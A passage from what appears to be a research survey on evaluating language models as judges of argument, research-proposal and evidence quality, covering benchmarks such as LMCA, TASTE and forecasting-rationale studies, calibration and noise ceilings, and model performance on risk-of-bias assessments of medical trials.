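The two scores also rank some real models differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash ordered critiques better than GPT-5 Nano but had a larger absolute error, and chance would not easily explain either difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ordered critiques no better than chance, yet its absolute error was about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash's. One possible reason is that the average expert rating is only a little over 0.3, so a judge that gives low ratings by default will be close to the experts on many critiques even if it doesn't understand them.

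Turning on a model's reasoning mode made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error was 0.086 with it and 0.090 without, while Claude Sonnet 4's was 0.112 with it and 0.098 without. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where they can check the answers, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. All the models wrote out some reasoning before giving a rating, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning is useless.

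### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026 the team combined LMCA with two other tests to form the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA makes up 60% of the index. Another 20% comes from ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, and 20% from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. A model that guesses at random scores 0.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score as of 10 August, at 73.6 plus or minus 2.1 points (95% interval). Anthropic, which makes Claude, collaborated on the project. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible score is about 91, because the expert ratings contain some noise. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the team loosely expected models to start approaching the limit on LMCA around August 2027.

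The index reveals very little about calibration, because its LMCA score is the correlation that Epoch AI reports. DTBench counts correct answers, and ACCoRD compares a model's answers only with each other. If a model moved every LMCA rating halfway towards 1, its index would stay the same, even though it would now rate worthless critiques at least 0.5, which the rubric reserves for critiques that pose a significant problem.

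### Training a judge on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a post from the LMCA project, shows how far a model's ratings can be from the right level. The team started with Qwen 3.6-27B and asked it to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first. They then averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. For example, if the model gave 50% to "6" and 50% to "8", the result would be 7. This takes much less compute than sampling several long answers, and the ranking error was only slightly higher (0.108 against 0.100).

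One test set contained 100 critiques that the experts had rated 0.1 or lower.

| Worthless critiques written by | Number | Untrained model's average rating | Rated 0.9 or more before training | Rated 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model gave very high ratings to 29% of the worthless critiques written by models and 10% of those written by people. These percentages represent about 17 and 4 critiques, from one of five test sets, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The model may have overrated fluent, confident writing. The difference may also be partly due to how the team built LMCA, since they deliberately included some model-written critiques that other model judges had overrated.

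The model overrated critiques in general, and this was a bigger problem than any preference for model-written text. It gave worthless critiques written by people an average rating of 0.62, at least 0.52 above the experts' ratings, and it rated those written by models only 0.10 higher.

The team then trained the model on a few hundred expert ratings. For each critique, the training target was a bell curve over the ten digits, centred on the expert's rating. If the team had trained only the model's average rating to match the expert's, the model could have learned to rate a middling critique by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. The bell curve also penalises the model less for a near miss than for a large error.

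After training, the model rated none of the worthless critiques 0.9 or higher. A judge that gave every critique a low rating would pass that test too, but the model's ranking error also fell in all five test sets, closing about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. Lowering every rating by the same amount would not change the ranking error, so the model must have become better at telling good critiques from bad ones. These results don't show whether an expert would give about 0.7 to a critique that the model rates 0.7.

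Three rounds of training were also too few. On one test set, they lowered the ranking error from 0.111 to 0.076, while twelve rounds lowered it to 0.053 despite using fewer critiques.

The model might have improved by learning which styles go with low ratings. Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, while long expert-written ones are almost always strong. To check this, the team had the critiques reworded. The trained model kept its advantage over the untrained one, and its ratings hardly changed. It did less well on Mandarin translations, where training made the results worse in two of the five test sets. The team tried longer training in only one of the other three, where the Mandarin ranking error fell from 0.098 to 0.084 after three rounds and to 0.055 after twelve. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on memorised wording, but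 the model could still be using features that survive rewording, such as the structure of a critique.

### Earlier work and crowd ratings

Computer scientists studied argument quality for years before LMCA. In 2016, Habernal and Gurevych published a dataset in which people chose the more convincing of two arguments. In 2017, Wachsmuth and colleagues divided argument quality into three parts: whether the premises support the conclusion, whether the argument persuades its audience, and whether it helps to resolve the disagreement. Many later datasets used ratings from crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks online), and some contained arguments of only one or two sentences.

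People find it easier to choose between two arguments than to give each one a number. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into a strength s for each argument:

probability that argument i beats argument j = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

An argument with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. Doubling every strength would leave these probabilities the same, so the method can't be used to determine whether the arguments on a topic are all excellent or all poor. It can be used to test whether a judge orders arguments correctly, but not whether an argument deserves a rating of 0.9.

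In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) applied this method to 1,271 arguments that crowd workers had compared in 13,952 pairs. The best of twelve open-weight models, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, agreed with the workers' choices with a kappa of 0.493, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only one worker judged each pair, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from workers' careless or unusual choices.

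### Debate speeches

A model judge can rank debate speeches in roughly the right order but score them at the wrong level. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models on 631 opening speeches of about 600 words each. Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and older computer systems produced the rest. Fifteen crowd workers had rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech, and the models were given the same task.

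The stronger models ordered the speeches much as the crowd workers did but gave lower ratings. The difference varied across speeches, so adding a constant to the models' ratings would not remove it. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the expert debaters' speeches an average of about 4, roughly the same as the crowd workers did. It gave speeches from GPT-2, a language model from 2019, only about 1.5, almost two points less than the crowd workers did. The gap between good and bad speeches was therefore much larger in the model's ratings than in the crowd workers' ratings.

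Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that averaging fifteen people's ratings smooths out the extremes. That can explain why human ratings vary less from speech to speech, but averaging doesn't change the mean rating for a group of speeches, so it can't explain the gap of almost two points. Crowd workers may be lenient. Experts might have agreed with the model about the GPT-2 speeches, so this result shows miscalibration against the crowd but not necessarily against experts.

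Which judge looked better again depended on the measure. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher kappa with individual workers than the 70-billion-parameter version, because the spread of its ratings over the scale was more like that of the workers' ratings. But the larger model was better at ranking the speeches.

The five best judges also rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the expert debaters. No person rated the new speeches, so it is unclear whether they were better or the judges preferred their tidy structure. Since these judges' ratings differed most from people's on machine-made speeches, their ratings alone are weak evidence that GPT-4.1 debates better than experts.

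### The pull towards the middle

Some models used as judges rarely give scores at either end of the scale. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combined 46 tasks from 33 older datasets and tested eleven models, of which GPT-4.1 was the strongest. Judging the quality of arguments was among the hardest skills for the models, and larger models gained less on it than on most other skills.

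Two of the tasks asked for a rating such as low, average or high. With instructions alone, Mistral-22b chose the middle label in 1,666 of 2,000 cases, or 83%. Ajjour and colleagues suggest that it chose the "safe" option because people often disagree about the quality of an argument. They report this tendency for only one model, so it may not be common.

A judge that rates nearly every argument "average" will rarely differ much from the experts' ratings, and it may be well calibrated if most of the arguments are average. But its ratings are of little use for finding the best arguments, just as forecasts that always give the base rate are of little use for finding the most likely events.

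Showing Mistral-22b four rated examples cut its use of the middle label to 57%, but it also mislabelled more arguments. Its F1 score, which combines how often a model is right when it uses a label with the share of that label's true cases it finds, fell from 0.343 to 0.255 on one task and from 0.340 to 0.209 on the other.

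## What can be tested when experts disagree or no answer is known?

If one expert rates an argument 0.2 and another rates it 0.9, nobody can say whether a model that answers 0.5 is right. Researchers can still measure how much experts disagree and work out the best score a model could get given that disagreement. They can also check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, which requires no experts. When reasoning ends in a prediction, they can check whether reasoning that a judge rates highly leads to more accurate predictions.

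### Noise ceilings

A noise ceiling is the highest score a perfect judge could reach when the human labels are inconsistent. Suppose that in every pair of research proposals one is better, and each expert independently picks it 80% of the time. A perfect judge always picks the better proposal, but its measured accuracy against any one expert's choices is only 80%.

Without the right answers, researchers can't observe that 80% directly, but they can estimate it from how often two experts agree. If each expert is right with probability a, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

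agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

With a = 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so 68% agreement implies a ceiling of 80%. Likewise, 77% agreement implies a ceiling of 87%, and 53% implies 62%. A good judge can therefore agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other.

This calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that experts are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two experts then agree 75% of the time, and no judge can do better than that. If the same amount of disagreement were spread evenly over all pairs, the ceiling would be 85%. The average agreement rate therefore gives only a range for the ceiling.

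Analyses of ratings on a scale usually assume that each rating is a true value plus independent error. A perfect judge's correlation with one expert is then the square root of the correlation between two experts. Cooper and colleagues estimate from expert agreement that a perfect judge would score about 85 out of 100 on LMCA, their dataset of rated arguments. By the square-root formula, that score would correspond to a correlation of about 0.72 between two experts.

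### TASTE: judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time safety researcher). Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

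The table shows how often the two researchers in the other discussion pair shared a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question. Agreement by chance would be 50%.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion and the confidence filter together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% overall afterwards. The 68% is based on 58 comparisons, so its 95% interval extends at least 12 points either way. Of those comparisons, 30 came from one researcher, whose agreement with others rose only from 59% to 62%.

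For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They allowed each proposal to appear in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with an estimated 77% of these labels. The estimate varied between 70% and 82% across random choices of which pairs to remove to meet the limit.

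The 77% estimates human performance on clear cases, not a noise ceiling. If the labels and the other researchers' scores were equally reliable, a perfect judge could reach up to about 87%.

The nineteen models scored between 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 was best at 60%, Kimi K3 got 59%, Claude Opus 5 got 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol got 48%. On 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, and if nineteen models guessed independently, the best would reach 60% about half the time. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed to reason for longer, which is better evidence that it has some ability. Its accuracy rose by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

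The ranking of the models means little. In the main test, each model had to predict a particular researcher's preference. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgement instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, a change larger than most differences between models.

The gap between models (60%) and people (77%) is less certain than it looks, because four proposals account for 40 of the 92 pairs. On the other 52 pairs, human agreement was about 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%, a gap of 8 points, which is smaller than its standard error of about 9.

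Later releases did not reliably do better. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, scored 56% and 54%, slightly above Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July 2026 and were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they are no evidence that general progress had brought models' preferences closer to these researchers'.

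One cause of the models' errors is that they rate proposals higher for answering the research question, although the instructions told both researchers and models to judge the idea itself. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs written for different questions but only 31% of pairs written for the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models' accuracy on same-question pairs rose by an average of 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

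### Too little time?

One objection to TASTE is that neither the researchers nor the models had long enough to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal in all. The models answered from a single prompt and could not look up earlier work.

The researchers' disagreements support this objection. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. More time would probably have changed some of these scores.

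More time might not settle the rest. In 23% of the disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21%, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success. A noise ceiling counts all these differences as error, but two researchers who value novelty differently may both have judged the proposal correctly by their own standards.

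The comparison also favours people, because they discussed the proposals and the models did not. Before discussion, researchers who were strongly confident and saw a gap of at least two points between proposals for different questions agreed with other researchers 59% of the time, about the same as Fable 5's 60%, although the pairs were not the same. The fairest reading is that models do worse than researchers who have discussed the proposals. A developer could have several copies of a model debate each proposal, but Baig and colleagues did not test this.

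Measuring disagreement also helps researchers avoid reading too much into a tie. In a separate exercise, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare human-written proposals with model-written ones, without discussion or confidence ratings. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time. The tie is therefore weak evidence that the two kinds were equally good, because researchers who were guessing would have produced much the same result even if one kind had been clearly better.

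### Scoring against the spread of opinion

TASTE collects each model's probability that the first proposal is the preferred one, but scores only the model's choice. Baig and colleagues average the probabilities over both orders of the proposals and two versions of the prompt, then count an average above 50% as a vote for the first proposal. The accuracy figures therefore do not measure calibration.

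Suppose three of four experts prefer proposal A to proposal B. Three models also favour A, but with different probabilities. Each model's Brier score can be averaged over the four experts' votes.

| Probability given to A | Choice | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | A | 0.245 |
| 75% | A | 0.188 |
| 99% | A | 0.245 |

All three models make the same choice, but the one whose probability matches the experts' split gets the best Brier score. The underconfident model, at 51%, and the overconfident one, at 99%, score equally badly here.

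To measure calibration in this way, a researcher would ask the model for the probability that a randomly chosen expert prefers the first proposal, and score the answer against every expert's vote. If the model is well calibrated, about 70% of the votes on pairs where it gives a probability of 70% should be for the first proposal. This method can use the contested pairs that TASTE leaves out, because a model can correctly predict an even split. TASTE's underlying data contain up to 540 preferences between proposals for the same question, before removing ties. They come from only ten people, so they provide far less evidence than 540 independent votes would.

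For scores from 1 to 5, the model can give a probability for each score. The ranked probability score is a suitable measure, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of "1 or less", "2 or less" and so on. If an expert gives a 4, a model certain of a 3 gets a penalty of 1, and a model certain of a 1 gets a penalty of 3. The ordinary Brier score would penalise both equally.

A model that does well on such a test is calibrated about experts' opinions, not about the truth. If nine out of ten experts hold the same mistaken view of a proposal, the calibrated probability that a randomly chosen expert holds that view is still 90%.

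### Testing consistency

The probabilities of related claims constrain each other even when nobody knows whether the claims are true. For example, a claim can't be less likely than that claim and another both being true, so P(A) must be at least P(A and B).

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses such constraints to test forecasters before events resolve. In the paper's example, a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. The paper measures an inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. Forecasters that were more consistent by this measure tended to be more accurate, as judged by Brier scores on resolved questions. Consistency is therefore a useful early signal of accuracy, at least for questions similar to those tested.

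Inconsistent probabilities can lead to a certain loss. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a government will fall this year, and a 55% chance that it will fall and the opposition will win the election that follows. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, though its extra detail may make it sound more plausible. Someone who believed both numbers would think it fair to buy a ticket for 55 cents that pays $1 if both things happen, and to sell a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if the government falls. Making both trades would lose them at least 15 cents whatever happened, because whenever the ticket they bought pays $1, they owe $1 on the ticket they sold.

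| Outcome | Ticket bought | Ticket sold | Total, including the 15 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government falls, opposition wins | +$1 | −$1 | −$0.15 |
| Government falls, opposition loses | 0 | −$1 | −$1.15 |
| Government survives | 0 | 0 | −$0.15 |

The bettor loses in every case. Replacing both forecasts with 47.5% would also lower (improve) the sum of their Brier scores by at least 0.011, whatever happened. This proves that the original numbers were wrong without needing to know the outcome. But 0.011 over two questions is a small gain, so removing inconsistencies does not by itself make a poor forecaster good.

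ACCoRD, one of the tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, applies this approach to philosophy and other topics where answers may never be known. Separate copies of a model give probabilities or preferences, and the test checks whether their answers are consistent. A simple constraint on preferences is that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. Models generated nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and an automated pipeline checked them. Cooper and colleagues then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only those count towards the index. The manual check matters because a model may write a constraint that doesn't follow logically, which a judge with sensible beliefs would fail.

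Cooper and colleagues argue that if a model's answers to a set of questions are inconsistent with each other, people should not trust its reasoning on those questions by default. This is sound for large inconsistencies, but small ones may be random, because a model can give a different probability each time someone asks the same question. On TASTE, repeating the same prompt changed Fable 5's probability by an average of 4 percentage points and Qwen 3.7 Max's by 16. Averaging several answers to each question before checking them for consistency would separate random variation from a real conflict between beliefs.

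Another consistency test is to reverse the order of two proposals, which should make no difference. Doing so changed Qwen 3.7 Max's probabilities by an average of 25 points. Across nineteen models, those more sensitive to order tended to agree less with the researchers (correlation −0.46). This is weak evidence, because most of the models' accuracies were indistinguishable from chance.

### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

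A forecaster in a desert could give a 20% chance of no rain and an 80% chance of rain every day, split into 30% for rain with wind and 50% for rain without it. These probabilities are consistent with one another, so no set of bets at those odds would guarantee the forecaster a loss. But if it rains on 5% of days, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.61, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

Consistency tests can't detect an error when all of a judge's other beliefs are logically consistent with it. This limit is serious for philosophical questions. One judge could give utilitarianism a 10% chance of being right and another could give it 90%, and both would pass if they adjusted all their other answers to match.

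Some constraints are easy to satisfy without knowing anything. A judge that answers 50% to every question passes the test that P(A) is at least P(A and B), and the test that P(A) and P(not A) add up to 100%. It fails the test that P(A) equals P(A and B) plus P(A and not B), because the two parts add up to 100% rather than 50%. Using many types of constraint therefore makes a test harder to pass with uninformative answers. Agreement among several models can't replace these tests, because the models may share the same mistakes.

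### Checking reasoning against outcomes

Some judgements that seem to be matters of taste have measurable results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently a model chooses and interprets experiments on a fixed research problem. A separate coding agent runs the experiments, so the model's programming ability doesn't affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

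This does not contradict the poor results on TASTE. Opus 5.5 was not among the nineteen models that Baig and colleagues tested, and TasteVal leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, which is a large part of what TASTE's researchers were judging. But TasteVal avoids the problem of disagreement, because an experiment's score does not depend on anyone's opinion of the plan.

Forecasting tournaments allow a similar check on written reasoning, because forecasters often explain their probabilities and the events later resolve. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 55,463 forecasts with written rationales from a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Half of the rationales had 35 words or fewer.

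GPT-4o read each forecast and its rationale and scored sixty patterns of reasoning as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2). The patterns included using past data or base rates and reducing a complex situation to a single simple view. A statistical procedure combined the scores into one number, with weights fitted to the forecasts' accuracy. Extreme confidence and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) lowered this number most, and a rationale that matched the stated probability raised it most.

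The combined score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, measured relative to other recent forecasts on the same question, and 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. The second correlation is higher because luck has less effect on an average over many questions. Older methods, which mostly counted types of words, had correlations of 0.06 and 0.39. A forecaster's track record is still a better predictor if one exists. In a separate test that predicted one season's accuracy from the season before, past accuracy had a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the reasoning score.

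The score is better at finding bad forecasts than at finding the best ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine groups by their reasoning score. Average accuracy relative to the crowd improved by 0.09 Brier points from the lowest to the highest of the bottom three groups, but by only 0.01 within the middle three and 0.02 within the top three. A manager could use the score to decide which forecasts need a second look, but not to identify the best one.

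GPT-4o's training data probably included the outcomes of many of these events, which could have influenced its scores. Karvetski and colleagues therefore applied the same weights to forecasts collected after the model's knowledge cutoff. The correlations fell only slightly, to 0.16 for forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, so little of the result comes from outcomes in the training data.

GPT-4o only identified the patterns, and the tournament's outcomes determined how much each one counted, so these findings don't show that GPT-4o is a calibrated judge of reasoning. It is also unclear whether the weights would suit arguments in ethics or decision theory, where base rates are often unavailable and there are no outcomes for fitting new weights.

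People's ratings of the same kind of rationale were less informative than the reasoning score. In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated rationales for usefulness from 1 to 5. On the 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings, the average human rating had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, compared with 0.23 for the reasoning score. The correlations with forecasters' overall accuracy were 0.40 for the human ratings and 0.50 for the reasoning score.

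Human raters favoured long rationales. The square root of the word count had a correlation of 0.62 with the average rating, so length alone could account for 38% of the variation in ratings. In the full set of rationales, length had almost no relationship with the accuracy of the individual forecast. The raters' preference still had some basis, because people who wrote longer rationales were somewhat better forecasters overall (a correlation of 0.24).

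The comparison between GPT-4o and people was not quite fair, because GPT-4o saw each forecast's probability and rationale, while the human raters saw only the rationale. The raters therefore could not have noticed mismatches between the two, which were one of the most informative patterns. In the newer data, human ratings of helpfulness predicted the accuracy of single forecasts about as well as the reasoning score did.

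Even so, the result is a reason for caution about using expert ratings as reference labels. A model that exactly reproduced the tournament raters' average scores would get a perfect score for agreement with people, but its ratings would have a correlation of only 0.07 with how good the forecasts were.

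## How well do models judge the quality of evidence?

In most published tests, language models agree only modestly with human reviewers about the quality of medical trials. Several models did no better than they would have by giving every trial the most common grade. Human reviewers also disagree with each other a lot, and few of the tests collected probabilities from models, so they reveal little about calibration.

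### Risk of bias and certainty of evidence

Medicine has the most formal systems for judging evidence. Reviewers assess a single trial for risk of bias, the risk that flaws in how researchers ran or reported it pushed its result away from the truth.

The standard tool for randomised trials is RoB 2, which Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, released in 2019. It has five domains:

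- Randomisation: whether chance alone decided who got which treatment.
- Deviations from the intended treatment: whether patients or doctors departed from the plan in ways that could affect the result.
- Missing outcome data: whether the patients who dropped out could have changed the result.
- Measurement of the outcome: whether knowing who got which treatment could have influenced the measurements.
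- Selection of the reported result: whether the researchers ran several analyses and published the one they liked best.

In each domain, reviewers answer "signalling questions", such as whether the allocation sequence was random. An algorithm turns the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. A trial is at low risk overall only if all five domains are, and one high-risk domain puts the trial at high risk. Many reviews still use the older RoB 1, which rates seven domains as low, unclear or high risk.

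Reviewers use GRADE to rate the certainty of all the evidence about an outcome, taken together, on four levels from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, conflicting results, imprecise estimates, studies that don't quite fit the question, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. Ten well-run trials can therefore provide low-certainty evidence if they are small and their results conflict.

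### Kappa, sensitivity and specificity

Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, had OpenAI's o3 and a panel of three people rate 50 trials with RoB 2. Neither saw the ratings that the authors of earlier reviews had given the same trials. The published ratings add up to this table for overall risk:

| | o3: low | o3: some concerns | o3: high | Total |
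|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel: low | 7 | 6 | 2 | 15 |
| Panel: some concerns | 3 | 11 | 10 | 24 |
| Panel: high | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Total | 12 | 21 | 17 | 50 |

If the panel's ratings are taken as correct, sensitivity is the share of high-risk trials that the model also rated high-risk, here 5 of 11 (45%). Specificity is the share of the other trials that the model did not rate high-risk, here 27 of 39 (69%).

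The model and the panel gave the same rating to 23 trials, or 46%. Some of that agreement is luck. If both had handed out the same numbers of each grade at random, they would have agreed on about 35% of the trials. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds this level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The unweighted kappa is (0.46 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.17. Gandhi and colleagues report 0.23 because they give half credit for ratings that are one grade apart. Kappas from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same weights.

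### Tests on medical trials

*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered comparison of four models. It used 100 trials that Cochrane reviewers had rated with RoB 1 and 100 that meta-analysts publishing in leading medical journals had rated with RoB 2. The published ratings were the reference labels.

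| Model | Kappa, RoB 1 | Kappa, RoB 2 | Sensitivity to high risk, RoB 2 | Specificity, RoB 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| o3 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Grok 3 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

On RoB 2, the 95% interval for every model's kappa included zero. Gemini had the highest kappa but found only 5% of the high-risk trials, so kappa alone would be a poor guide for finding them. Sensitivity also depends on which ratings count as positive, and o3's rises from 0.55 to 0.96 if "some concerns" counts as well as "high".

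The models were generally too strict. One possible reason is that they failed to find the trials' protocols, which a reviewer needs to judge whether researchers reported results selectively. But overall agreement hardly changed when Nyrhi and colleagues filled in the reference rating for selective reporting. In the 50-trial study, o3 was also stricter than people, rating 34% of trials as high risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the review authors.

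GPT-4o made the opposite error in Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*. It rated 30 of 75 trials as high risk on RoB 1, while Cochrane reviewers rated 53 that way, and its kappa was 0.215. The model saw only the methods section of each paper, so it may have missed problems that appeared elsewhere.

*Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet by having it rate the risk of bias in 40 trials using RoB 2. Half of the assessments concerned the effect of being assigned a treatment, and half the effect of sticking to it. The model's overall ratings matched Cochrane's 57.5% of the time in the first group and 70% in the second. The 70% is less impressive than it looks, because Cochrane's reviewers rated all twenty trials in that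 group as high risk, so a model that always answered "high risk" would have matched them every time.

Some of the model's errors came from not following RoB 2's rules. When Huang and colleagues applied the official algorithm to the model's answers to the signalling questions, agreement in the second group rose from 70% to 90%. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests for this kind of error by checking whether a model's ratings at each level follow from its answers at the level below.

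Models also misjudge facts they have found. Claude 3.5 Sonnet quoted a passage saying that a psychologist had generated the randomisation list with Excel's random number function, then answered that the paper gave no information about randomisation. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) examined 74 disagreements between o3-mini and Cochrane on 29 trials. In 55 of them, the model had extracted the same key facts as the reviewers but judged them differently.

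Training a model on past ratings can improve its judgements. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, trained Gemma 2 9B on 4,321 RoB 1 judgements and tested it on 161 new ones from 24 trials. Training raised accuracy from 52–60% to about 74%, with the exact figures depending on which of two clinicians selected the passages for the model to read. The clinicians' checks of the model's output then raised accuracy to 82–84.5%. They never changed a correct judgement to a wrong one, but one fixed only 13 of 42 errors and the other 18 of 43. They may have trusted the model too much or disagreed with the reference labels.

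Like Brier scores, these percentages need a baseline. The last column shows how often a judge would match the reference by always giving the most common grade.

| Study | Model | Ratings compared | Model's agreement | Most common grade every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, first group | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Overall, RoB 2 | 57.5% | 60% |
| Huang and colleagues, second group | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Overall, RoB 2 | 70% | 100% |
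| Rose and colleagues | GPT-4o | Overall, RoB 1 | 51% | 71% |
| Gandhi and colleagues | o3 | Overall, RoB 2, against the panel | 46% | 48% |
| Lai and colleagues | o3-mini | Domains, RoB 2, low risk or not | 73–76% | 79% |
| Li and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | Domains, RoB 1 | 73–74% | 68% |

Only the fine-tuned model beat the baseline. GPT-4o still showed some ability to tell grades apart, since its kappa was reliably above 0, the value for a judge that always gives the same grade. But the other models, including GPT-4o, gave some grades much too often, which lowered their agreement more than their modest ability to tell grades apart raised it.

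All the models in the table are now outdated. GPT-5, from August 2025, has also been replaced, but it did much better in Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*. Its overall RoB 2 ratings matched Cochrane's on 91% of 97 trials, with a kappa of 0.78, compared with 0.44 for o3-mini.

This result may not generalise, because all 97 trials came from one Cochrane review of mental health programmes, published in 2023, and GPT-5's training data may have included the review's ratings. The overall rating is also supposed to follow from the ratings in the five domains, so it is surprising that GPT-5 made no errors in separating low-risk trials from the rest overall when its accuracy on the same kind of distinction within the domains was only 80% to 98%.

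Liang and colleagues also checked whether the trial reports supported the reasons the models gave. About 35% of GPT-5's claims had no support in the retrieved passages. The check used only five short passages per claim, and the share of supported claims rose with the number of passages, so some of these claims probably had support elsewhere in the report.

### How far reviewers disagree

Human reviewers often disagree about the risk of bias in the same trial. *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* (Sahu, 2026), a letter, cites a study in which agreement between experienced reviewers using RoB 2 had an overall kappa of just 0.16. Kappa for individual domains ranged from 0.04 to 0.45.

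Reviewers agree with each other more often when they have first agreed on how to apply the rules. In the study by Gandhi and colleagues, the panel's members had an overall kappa of 0.56 with each other. The two reviewers who set the reference labels for the fine-tuned model settled their criteria in advance and agreed on 149 of 161 judgements, though they used the simpler RoB 1.

Reviewers sometimes disagree about the quality of evidence because they apply different standards. When a paper said only that a trial was randomised, some Cochrane reviewers assumed that experienced investigators had done it properly, while Huang and colleagues' reviewers counted only what the paper reported. In such cases a model can't match both groups, however well it reads the paper.

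Nyrhi and colleagues point out that human reviewers typically reach kappas of only 0.15 to 0.20 on RoB 2, not far above their models' 0.06 to 0.13. This comparison favours the models, because published ratings are usually a consensus of at least two reviewers and so are more reliable than one person's ratings. A fairer comparison uses the 50 trials that both o3 and the panel rated, where the panel had a kappa of 0.36 with the original review authors and o3 had 0.14.

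Agreement with experts also tends to be higher on explicit checklists. *Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models* (Xia, Lai and colleagues, 2025) found that three models were 81% to 83% accurate on an eight-item checklist. But the experts looked at the models' answers before settling the reference labels, which may have raised the measured accuracy.

### Certainty across a body of evidence

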